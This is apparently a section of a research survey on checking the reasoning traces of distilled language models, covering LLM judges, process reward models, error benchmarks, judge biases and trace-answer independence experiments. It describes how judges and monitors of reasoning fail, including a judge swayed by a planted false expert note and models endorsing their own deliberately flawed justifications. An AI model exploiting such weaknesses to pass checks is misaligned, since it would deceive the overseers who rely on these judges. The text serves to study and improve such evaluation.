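The medical audit and the Filtered Reasoning Score use a language model to grade reasoning, so the model's mistakes affect their results. Researchers can measure those mistakes by giving a checker traces in which people have already marked the errors. The best checkers do well on short school-maths solutions and much worse on long traces like those of the R1-Distill students.

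### Judges and process reward models

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with the question, the trace cut into numbered steps, a rubric (written instructions on what counts as an error) and sometimes the correct answer. It returns a label for each step or a list of faults. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to describe each fault, list the steps it affects, rate its severity from neutral to fatal, and give a quotation as evidence. To score the judge, they count a step as wrong if the judge lists it under any fault of at least minor severity.

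A process reward model only scores steps. In its usual form it reads the question $Q$ and the trace up to step $i$, and returns a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_i=f(Q,s_1,\dots,s_i).$$

Developers train process reward models on labelled steps. Human labels are expensive, so many use an automatic method, in which a model finishes the solution several times from a given step and the share of correct answers becomes the label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. For example, solutions that continue from the false claim that 289 is prime still reach $n=12$, so the automatic method would give the claim a high label. This is a serious flaw in a checker meant to find bad reasoning behind right answers.

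Human labels have problems too. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that these models often give high scores to plausible wrong steps. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones, even in solutions that fail.

Şenol and colleagues used a cheaper kind of checker, a contradiction classifier, but they cite earlier work in which scores from this kind of classifier had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements.

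### From step scores to a trace score

Evaluators usually choose a cutoff score to locate an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and accepts the solution if no step does. To rank whole traces, evaluators must combine each trace's step scores into a single number, and how they combine them can reverse the ranking.

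| Trace | Step scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Trace A ranks higher by mean score, and trace B ranks higher by minimum score. The minimum suits a proof because one false step breaks the argument. If a reader consults the trace for separate facts, the mean is more suitable. The step error rate in the medical audit is this kind of average.

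A long trace can fail on its minimum score without containing any error. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a flawless trace of eight steps has a 15% chance of at least one rejection, while a flawless trace of 50 steps has a 64% chance. The mean score can miss a real error in a long trace, because one fatal error among 50 steps barely changes it.

### Benchmarks with known errors

ProcessBench, from 2024, gives a checker a maths solution and asks for the first wrong step, or a verdict that there isn't one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the scoring. If $a$ is the accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ the accuracy on sound ones, then

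$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The F1 score penalises a checker that approves nearly everything. One early process reward model recognised 98.4% of the sound GSM8K solutions but located the error in only 24.2% of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 38.8, while the plain average of the two accuracies was 61.3.

PRMBench (2025) tests checkers on every step, but it uses errors that a language model inserted into correct solutions. Pandit and colleagues point out that such errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. They also note that only about 10% of ProcessBench questions are open-ended. On the rest, a checker that has the correct answer can score well without checking the reasoning.

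Process reward models are still improving on both tests. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench for a 14B model that writes an analysis of each step before judging it. They say it outperforms strong rivals, but in their table o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scores 87.9 on ProcessBench. They also leave out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 according to Pandit and colleagues.

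That Qwen model's score fell to 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit and colleagues. The benchmark contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Weak checkers failed because they approved almost every step. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones, as calculated from its two published scores.

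Two other benchmarks test checkers on harder and longer material. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VerifierBench, which has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. DeltaBench, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), has 1,236 long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging 4,418 tokens each. The table gives recent scores, all computed with the same formula but on different units (steps, whole proofs or sections of a trace).

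| Benchmark | Checker | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Hard2Verify, single steps | GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Hard2Verify, single steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| VerifierBench, verdict only | GPT-5.5 | 76.0 |
| VerifierBench, verdict and reasons | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.1 |
| DeltaBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 |
| DeltaBench | Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, combined | 61.5 |

A coin toss would score 50 on this measure, so the DeltaBench results are poor. DeltaBench is also the closest of the three to what a distilled reasoning model writes. The formula penalizes imbalance, so a cautious judge that flags few steps but is usually right about them can score badly and still be useful. On Hard2Verify, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps, but 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

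The prompt may affect a checker's score as much as the model does. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 on Hard2Verify with the benchmark's plain prompt, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5 with a longer prompt written by Wang, Singh and colleagues. When they tested both prompts on GPT-5.4, it scored only 1.4 points lower with the longer one, but the effect may be larger for other models.

VerifierBench also shows that a checker can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues compared each model's explanation with the experts' analysis. The share of invalid proofs that models correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 points when a rejection counted only if the model's reasons were also right.

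### Long traces that correct themselves

Reasoning models often revise their work as they go. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of recent steps and 6.1 checks of a whole solution per trace. When a model corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right and more likely to contribute to the final answer. Checks made after a first full answer seem to achieve less, since *First Try Matters* (2025) found that they mostly confirm that answer.

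These corrections make it hard to say what an error is. In a ten-step trace, for example, step 3 might be false, steps 4 and 5 might build on it, and step 6 might correct the mistake by restarting from step 2, with every later step sound. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake, so this trace would have three wrong steps. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) marks a step as incorrect if later reasoning has to correct it, which covers at least step 3. An evaluator who cares only about the argument behind the final answer would count no errors. The step error rate for the same trace could therefore range from 0% to 30%.

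Taking the minimum step score would give this trace a low score, even though its answer depends only on sound steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues for the minimum because a chain is correct only if every step is, but accepts that this reasoning fails when a later step can correct an earlier one.

A step checker points to the wrong step less often when it can also see the steps that follow. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues showed a checker only the text up to each step, it found the first error in 49.2% of cases and pointed to the wrong step in 37.6%. Showing it the later steps as well reduced the wrong-step rate to 15.7%, mainly because it stopped flagging useful detours as errors.

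Later steps can also expose a mistake that looked harmless at first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that the first step a checker rejects may only be the consequence of an earlier mistake. They prove that a checker can't reliably detect such cases if it judges each step only by the text before it.

Judging each step in isolation, as the medical audit did, keeps a persuasive overall story from swaying the judge. This works for short explanations in which each step makes its own factual claims. But in a distilled model's trace of several thousand tokens, the judge would also need the later steps to identify which claims the model withdrew.

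The simplest solution may be to record both errors and corrections. *ExComm* (2026) prompts for the step where each factual error occurred and the step, if any, where it was corrected. An evaluator can then report the share of steps that are false and the share that the student left uncorrected.

There is still little data for testing step checkers on backtracking. *ReasoningLens* (2026) labels checks and backtracking in reasoning traces, but it has only 130 traces and their errors are artificial.

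### Right answers with flawed steps

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tested the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and reports that 50 to 69% of each model's correct answers, averaged over three tasks, rested on fundamentally flawed reasoning. Rates on individual tasks ranged from 44% for Mistral on GSM8K to 84% for Qwen on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Advani didn't distil the models for the study, so these results don't show the effect of distillation.

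LLM judges scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. The trace's score is the mean of its step scores, and Advani calls a trace flawed if its score is below 0.8. A single wrong step therefore makes a four-step trace flawed (0.75) but not a five-step trace (0.80). Two partly flawed steps also make a four-step trace flawed, and "fundamentally flawed" seems too strong a label for that. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, but reports no human verdicts on the traces to show which alarms were false.

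Advani suggests that Qwen had the highest rate because its longer traces gave it more chances to go wrong. That would follow if a trace's score were the minimum of its step scores, but it needn't follow for a mean. If every step independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the mean falls below 0.8 about 34% of the time for a four-step trace and 7% of the time for a ten-step trace. Longer traces do worse if the average step is already below the threshold, or if quality declines along the way. Advani did find that errors tended to come in the second half of a trace, so the explanation could still be right.

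The study also reports "substantial" agreement between three LLM judges on 500 steps, with a kappa of 0.657, but the judges can make the same mistakes. Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps into types by hand but gives no figure for how often a person agreed with the scores.

The paper doesn't make clear which judges produced these rates. The main text names three models and the three-level scale, while the appendix names two different models and a yes-or-no question about whether the supplied context fully supports the step. If the appendix describes the setup actually used, a true fact that the tested model recalled from memory could count as a flaw, which might help explain the high rates on HotpotQA.

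Before distillation, the medical study's judge found errors in only 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's steps on GSM8K and 9.2% on ARC-Challenge. Qwen3-8B is newer and better than Advani's three models, but the contrast suggests strict scoring explains part of Advani's 50 to 69%. The phenomenon is real, but Advani's study doesn't establish how common it is.

Wang, Singh and colleagues provide another estimate, for much longer traces. They had a jury of four open models examine 1,920 solutions, averaging about 150 steps each, that Nemotron-3-Super wrote for AIME 2026 problems. The jury found at least one fault in 97% of the traces with wrong answers and in 33% of those with right answers. Traces with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal faults, compared with 0.17 for those with right answers. Nobody checked these faults by hand, but the large difference suggests that the jury was detecting something real.

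### A wrong justification for a right answer

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models notice bad reasoning attached to a correct answer. They asked each of ten models to write a correct answer with a deliberately flawed justification, then asked the same model in a separate prompt to judge what it had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

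GPT-5's result is surprising because it was the best of the 29 checkers in the original Hard2Verify tests. A model could also score low by failing to follow the instructions when writing its text. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked for this with an automated verifier and some manual review, and found that malformed outputs were rare and didn't account for the overall patterns. There were few trials, though, and the standard error for GPT-5 was 0.16. The experiment provides better evidence against letting a model review its own work than for ranking judges.

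### Biases and remedies

Judges also respond to things other than the reasoning. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists documented preferences for long or stylish answers, the judge's own output and whatever conclusion the prompt suggests. In its example, a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but a false note from a supposed expert still lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70, which turned a pass into a fail. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) deals with a similar risk, that a judge will stay close to scores it has already seen.

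These biases matter for distillation because training on a teacher's traces changes the student's style and often the length of its answers. If the judge is the teacher or a closely related model, it may also prefer the student's new style because that style resembles the judge's own. Choosing a judge from another model family is an easy precaution. The style swap in the medical audit is a more direct test, but it takes more work.

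There is less evidence on how showing the judge the correct answer affects its verdicts. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, ran four models on PRMBench with and without the correct answer, and 11 of 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study measured overall accuracy at finding errors, which might hardly change if a judge became more lenient towards solutions with right answers and harsher towards those with wrong ones. Evaluators should therefore still hide the answer in at least part of an audit.

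Combining several verdicts improves step checking considerably. Wang, Singh and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b three times on each Hard2Verify solution and let the three copies debate the faults they had found. The score reached 82.3, 13 points above the best single run, for less than a sixth of the cost of one pass by Claude Opus 4.6. Simply collecting every fault the copies reported independently captured most of the gain. A majority vote did much worse because the copies rarely named exactly the same step, so voting discarded many real errors.

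Kong and colleagues instead trained a 35B model on expert annotations and ran it eight times, accepting a proof only if all eight runs approved. It scored 82.1 on 94 proofs kept out of training, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The eight-run rule increased the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell by only two points.

Step checkers still need to be checked against human labels, separately for each kind of label. *BiasTrace* (2026) compared its judge with human annotations of reasoning traces and dropped two labels because agreement was too low (a kappa below 0.3). An overall agreement figure could have hidden the low agreement on those two labels.

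### When a difference is more reliable than a rate

A judge can be wrong about how many errors two models make and still be right about which makes more. Let $e$ be the true share of wrong items, $s$ the share of wrong items that the judge rejects, and $f$ the share of sound items that it rejects by mistake. The measured error rate is

$$m=se+f(1-e)=f+(s-f)e.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same before and after distillation, the difference is

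$$m_{\text{after}}-m_{\text{before}}=(s-f)(e_{\text{after}}-e_{\text{before}}).$$

The constant $f$ cancels out. As long as the judge rejects wrong items more often than sound ones, the measured change has the right sign.

The VerifierBench results show how this works with real judges. Suppose the true share of invalid proofs rises from 40% to 60%.

| Judge | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects valid proofs | Measured before | Measured after | Measured rise |
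|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 21.1% | 42.0% | 52.4% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 17.3% | 24.2% | 6.9 points |

The two judges give very different rates. Both detect the increase but underestimate it, in relative as well as absolute terms. The true rate grew by half, but GPT-5.5 would show growth of about 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 40%.

All this depends on $f$ and $s$ being the same for both models. Distillation could break that condition in either direction. If the judge marks correct steps as errors because of the student's new style, $f$ rises and the student appears to make more errors than it does. If the student now writes its errors in an expert's style, they may be harder to spot, so $s$ falls and the judge misses part of a real increase in errors.

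A judge with constant error rates can't exaggerate a difference, because $s-f$ can't be greater than 1. In the medical audit, however, Kimi found a gap of 20 points where the clinicians found 13. If the clinicians were right and the excess isn't sampling error, Kimi's error rates must have differed between the two students. The direction of the result still holds, because the clinicians found it too.

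An evaluator can test the condition by having people label some steps from both models and estimating $s$ and $f$ separately for each model. The corrected error rate is then $(m-f)/(s-f)$. Labels from only one model, or a single agreement figure pooled across both, wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Formal checks

A program can check steps that have an exact meaning. *VeryTrace* (2026) turns a trace into a small program and verifies it step by step. When a check fails, the system can report the reason, for example that a calculation gives 42 where the trace has 35. Proof assistants such as Lean are more rigorous, but they require the problem and every step to be in a formal language.

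Either way, the guarantee applies to the translation. If a translator repairs a bad step, the program will approve an argument that the student never wrote. In an audit of reasoning, this is worse than rejecting a good step, because it hides the errors the audit is meant to find.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) presents a method in which a language model checks a written proof block by block. On Hard2Verify, the method caught every error in about as many proofs as the baseline did, and it outperformed the baseline on a benchmark of errors in research papers.

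Formal methods are promising for distilled maths models, whose steps are often calculations, but much less so for medicine. A program can recompute a drug dose, but it can't determine from the text alone whether a disease impairs the kidney's ability to dilute urine or to concentrate it.

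## Traces checked by rule and rated by readers

A program can check reasoning without a judge if every question calls for the same few steps. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used such questions in an experiment in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They also trained some student models on deliberately wrong traces, and these models sometimes answered better than those trained on correct traces.

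### A question in two steps

One question lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan, nearly all of them jobs with dates, and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. He was at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

The trace for this question has two steps. The classification step names the relation between the two periods, here "during" (the other options are "equal", "overlap" and "mix"). The retrieval step quotes the fact that contains the answer. The dataset records the right relation and fact, so a program can compare both with the student's trace. For the wrong traces, the team used a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct final answer.

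This tests content better than comparing a student's wording with its teacher's. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) measured reasoning fidelity by word overlap, so a student that copied its teacher's trace but changed one date would still score well.

The rule covers very little reasoning, though. The hard part of the question is comparing dates, and the trace doesn't include that comparison. A student must already have found the answer to quote the right fact, so the trace mostly records a result and leaves little room to work it out in writing.

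### Answers after correct and wrong traces

Bhambri and colleagues used three datasets. CoTemp QA has questions about overlapping periods, like the one above. MARCO has real search queries with long web passages, and bAbI has short artificial stories that test simple deductions. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Dataset and student | Before training | Trained on answers only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on wrong traces |
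|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces led to better answers than wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons and to worse answers in three. Wrong traces had an 11-point advantage for Qwen3-1.7B on CoTemp QA, which is too large to be sampling error on 950 questions. The 2.7-point advantage of correct traces for Llama-3.1-8B could easily be chance.

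In five of the seven rows, students trained on answers alone beat those trained on correct traces. If correct traces don't help, testing wrong ones can't show much about whether correctness matters. The clear exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct traces helped most but wrong ones still produced about three quarters of the gain. Oddly, though, Qwen scored only 3.4% after training on answers alone, while the smaller Llama model scored 33.4%. Qwen may have been failing to give answers in the expected form, and almost any trace might have fixed that.

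The students trained on wrong traces didn't always write wrong traces. On CoTemp QA they quoted the right fact for 57% to 75% of the questions, although their training traces were supposed to contain irrelevant facts. On MARCO they found the right passage more often than the students trained on correct traces, at 52.5% versus 40.6% for Qwen and 43.9% versus 21.4% for Llama. Bhambri and colleagues don't explain these results. Checking by rule avoids a judge's mistakes, but the rule can also be faulty, and this one may have been lenient. Another possibility is that some of the "wrong" training traces contained the right passage.

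A student can still give a correct answer after a trace that does not support it. Asked about Hasratyan, the 1B Llama student trained on wrong traces named the relation as "overlap", twice quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, and then correctly answered with the museum. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that such students learn the structure of the trace and ignore its meaning. This seems plausible, since the training loss rewards a student for reproducing the wrong trace and the right answer together.

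### A test of independence and a figure of 28%

To support their claim that trace and answer are unrelated, Bhambri and colleagues ran a chi-squared test, which asks whether two yes-or-no properties vary independently. Suppose $a$ questions have a correct trace and a correct answer, $b$ a correct trace and a wrong answer, $c$ a wrong trace and a correct answer, and $d$ neither. With $N$ questions in all,

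$$\chi^2=\frac{N(ad-bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}.$$

A value above 3.841 would reject independence at the usual 5% level. The two small students scored 0.34 and 2.93, and the paper concludes that "the null hypothesis is correct". But failing to reject independence doesn't prove it, and a value of 2.93, with a p-value of about 0.09, isn't strong evidence for it.

The test is also weak when one group is small. Suppose a student writes only 40 correct traces for 950 questions, and answers 60% of those questions correctly but only 46% of the others. $\chi^2$ is then about 3.0, so the test does not detect the 14-point difference. Bhambri and colleagues ran the test only on students trained on wrong traces, where correct traces should be rarest. Students trained on correct traces would have been a better choice.

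The paper's best-known number is hard to interpret. According to the abstract, correct traces led to correct solutions "only for 28% test-set problems". This could mean that the trace and answer were both correct on 28% of all problems, or that the answer was correct in 28% of the cases where the trace was. On the project page, Bhambri and colleagues say correct traces led to correct answers 28% "of the time", which favours the second reading. But the paper never defines the figure or specifies which student models and datasets it covers.

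The 28% figure doesn't follow from the error analysis either. That analysis reports how often a correct trace came before a wrong answer, and its percentages only make sense as shares of the correct traces. For Llama on MARCO the figure is 94.76%, which can't be a share of all questions if a third of the answers were right. On this reading, answers after correct traces were right 48% and 57% of the time on CoTemp QA, 5% and 7% on MARCO, and about 95% on bAbI. These rates differ so much between datasets that a single average wouldn't mean much.

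On MARCO, Llama answered 34% of all questions correctly but only 5% of those with a correct trace, so trace and answer correctness appear to be negatively related rather than independent. One possible reason is that the questions whose passages are easiest to find also have long answers that are hard for a program to match.

The experiments show that small student models can learn correct answers and wrong traces together, so a correct answer is not enough to infer a good trace. They don't show that answer and trace correctness are unrelated in general, and they cover only two-step traces and students of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

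### What readers thought of the traces

Bhambri and colleagues also compared what helps a student model with what helps a person. For CoTemp QA, they collected DeepSeek-R1's traces, kept those with correct answers, and had GPT-4o-mini write a short summary of each trace and a separate explanation of its reasoning. Adding the correct two-step traces gave them four kinds of training data. They trained four student models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind in turn.

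R1's own traces produced the most accurate answers in every student except Qwen3-8B, and the two-step traces produced the least accurate. This fits the idea that a trace helps when it works out part of the answer, since R1 goes through the dates one by one.

The reader study had 100 participants in four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of trace for the same five questions and rated it from 1 to 5. The table averages six ratings of clarity and three of workload (mental demand, effort and frustration), and shows two of the clarity ratings separately.

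| Kind of trace | Clarity | No major gaps | Consistent with the facts | Workload |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1 trace | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 4.59 |
| Summary of R1 trace | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.43 |
| Explanation of R1 trace | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.29 | 2.50 |
| Correct two-step trace | 4.77 | 4.72 | 4.84 | 2.53 |

Readers found R1's traces the hardest to follow by a wide margin. Length may explain much of this, since an R1 trace is hundreds of words long and a two-step trace is only a couple of sentences, but the study can't separate the effect of length from that of style.

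The ratings also don't measure how good the reasoning is. Readers gave the two-step traces 4.72 for having no major gaps, although these traces leave out the comparison of dates. The facts were on the page, so readers could compare the dates themselves.

One of the five examples shows why a clear account still needs checking. The question is what other position Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he was a member of Canada's House of Commons from 1867 to 1874. Two answers are correct by the dates supplied, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate, and the R1 trace finds both. The explanation rejects the second on the grounds that nobody may sit in both chambers, an argument that is not in the trace. Readers still rated the explanations as much more consistent with the facts than the R1 traces, on average across the five examples.

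### Traces that help another model

Models can read traces too. In *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected more than 90,000 traces from 12 open models and measured how much each trace helped a weaker model. The questions came from the maths and science tests MATH and GPQA and from Connections, a word-grouping puzzle.

The weaker model receives the first $k$ steps of a trace and has to finish the problem. If $f(k)$ is how often it succeeds and the trace has $m$ steps, its transfer utility is

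$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}f(k).$$

If the weaker model succeeds 20%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time as it sees more of a four-step trace, the transfer utility is 57.5%. If the trace skips the useful steps and gives only the answer at the end, the rates might be 20%, 20%, 20% and 90%, for a transfer utility of 37.5%. A trace that opened with the answer would score very well, so Roytburg and colleagues use a second measure that rewards traces whose help is spread evenly.

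A 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 had the third-highest transfer utility of the 12 models, but its traces were also the second longest. This is consistent with the reader study, in which R1's traces were good for training other models but tiring for people to read.

The 32B R1-Distill student wrote much shorter traces than the updated R1. Its traces helped the weaker models less on maths (40.6% against 54.9%) and science (47.3% against 63.3%) but more on the word puzzles (53.2% against 44.2%). The comparison is only suggestive because this student learned from the original R1. Roytburg and colleagues also didn't test the student's base model, so they can't say what distillation changed.

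Their main conclusion is that more accurate models write less helpful traces. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 82%, and came eleventh in transfer utility, while Llama-Nemotron-Nano had the lowest, 49%, and came first. But they measured transfer utility only on problems that the model that wrote the trace had solved. A less accurate model solves mostly easy problems, and the model reading its traces would do well on those anyway. On GPQA, for instance, Llama-Nemotron-Nano's transfer utility of 84.4% covers only the 37% of questions it got right. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility, −0.47, is also too weak to be statistically significant with 12 models.

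It would be fairer to rank the models on problems that all of them solved. Roytburg and colleagues had 902 such problems, but used them to test whether reward models (models trained to score responses) favour helpful traces. They found almost no correlation between reward scores and helpfulness.

Transfer utility doesn't measure truth either. A false statement that pushes the weaker model towards the right option would raise the score.

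### Search traces in mazes

The idea that a trace's content may not matter for the answer has its most striking support in mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a group that includes Kambhampati, trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 grids. The training traces came from $A^*$, a standard search algorithm. $A^*$ keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

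$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. Each line of the trace adds a cell to the list or visits one. A program can replay the trace and reject it if, say, it enters a wall or visits a cell that was never on the list.

Earlier results on such traces had been encouraging. In *Beyond A\** (2024), models trained on $A^*$ traces reproduced the algorithm's output with no wrong tokens on more than 90% of test mazes.

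Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze. They later repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, with the traces written in English. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on the kind of maze used in training and on two unfamiliar kinds.

| Model and training | Same kind | Long corridors | Open caves |
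|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From scratch, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Traces greatly helped the models trained from scratch, and whether the traces belonged to the right maze made little difference. The model trained on traces swapped between mazes produced no valid traces. As the share of swapped training traces increased, accuracy fell and then rose again, so these models seem to have benefited more from a consistent pattern than from a meaningful one.

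The results for Qwen3-8B were different. It did better with correct traces than with swapped ones on all five kinds of test maze, by 23 points on the mazes with long corridors, and it mostly did worse with swapped traces than with none. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others, but the effect of swapping traces was not. Developers build distilled reasoning models from pretrained models, so the Qwen result is more relevant here, even if Qwen may have seen maze problems before.

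In the model trained from scratch on correct traces, valid traces are strongly connected with correct paths, although Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that a valid trace isn't a reliable sign of a correct path. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of that model's correct paths came with a valid trace. Across all five test sets, their published figures imply that about 98% of valid traces came with correct paths, compared with only about 3% of invalid traces. The rule accounts for part of this connection, because it rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model wrote.

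In another run, Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training. The share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest ones.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths could make valid traces less common among those paths. One model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another model, that share rose by about one percentage point. The first model's answers clearly improved while its reasoning got worse, a result found without a judge.

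### Should a trace be read as reasoning?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use the maze and question-answering experiments to argue in *Position* that researchers should stop treating traces as a record of a model's thinking. Training usually rewards the answer regardless of the trace's content, so the text need not mean what it appears to mean. A phrase like "wait, let me check" may appear because people write such things, whether or not any checking follows.

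They think a trace works more like a helpful addition to the prompt. It makes the right answer more likely, and it could do so even if a person couldn't make sense of it. They also cite work in which student models distilled on maths traces with largely incorrect calculations still improved a lot over their base models.

Kambhampati and colleagues also worry that traces can mislead users. In another study from their group, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the trace or a summary of it. The researchers therefore want trust in an answer to depend on whether the user or an outside program has verified it. They make an exception for tool calls, which must make sense outside the model because they have effects there.

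They claim only that traces don't need a readable meaning, not that traces never have one. That claim is well supported. The advice to stop looking for meaning in traces goes further, and the results for Qwen3-8B are a reason to doubt it. Whether a trace drives a particular model's answer is a separate question that has to be tested on that model.

However that question is resolved, the best reply to Kambhampati and colleagues is that if someone reads a trace, as a clinician might, or trains another model on it, its statements need to be true, whatever produced the answer. Roytburg and colleagues similarly treat traces as products in their own right, which people and other models use for auditing, teaching and reuse.

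The two positions are more compatible than they look. Checking the answer works well for mazes, where a program can quickly test a path, but clinicians often have to make decisions without such a check. If a correct answer is weak evidence that the trace is sound, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue, anyone who plans to use the trace has more reason to check it directly.

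## Changing the evidence to see whether the answer follows

An evaluator can also test a student without reading its trace, by changing a fact that the answer depends on and asking the question again. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on small student models that answer questions about scientific papers. After on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes, the students did better on the original papers and worse on edited copies.

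### One edit and two correct answers

In an invented example, a paper describes a program that labels nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and the question is which language the program was trained on.

| Illustration | Original paper | Edited paper |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive sentence | We trained the tagger on 12,000 Finnish sentences. | We trained the tagger on 12,000 Estonian sentences. |
| Correct answer | Finnish | Estonian |

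If a table caption mentions the Finnish data, it has to change too, but the question and the rest of the paper stay the same. The student receives one version at a time and generates a new response to each. If it answers "Finnish" both times, it has kept an answer that the edited paper doesn't support, which Xu and colleagues call evidence bypass.

Their real edits change a name, a number, a comparison, the direction of a result or one item in a short list, or turn a yes into a no. Before testing any model, they checked by program and by hand that each edited paper supported only the new answer.

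The questions come from two datasets. QASPER, from *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. They are the kind a reader might ask after seeing only the title and abstract. *PeerQA* (2025) has 579 questions from peer reviews, and the papers' authors supplied the answers. Xu and colleagues kept the questions with short, definite answers, which a program can grade.

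The main student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, and the teacher was a 30B model from the same family. The test prompt included instructions to use only the paper, cite paragraphs for each claim and say so if the evidence was missing. Responses were limited to 768 tokens, so the results, like those of the medical audit, concern short explanations rather than traces of thousands of tokens.

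### What the test measures

Counterfactual accuracy is the share of questions that the student answers correctly from the edited paper. Bypass is the share on which it keeps the old answer, out of the questions it first got right:

$$\text{bypass}=\Pr(\text{old answer on edited paper}\mid\text{right answer on original paper}).$$

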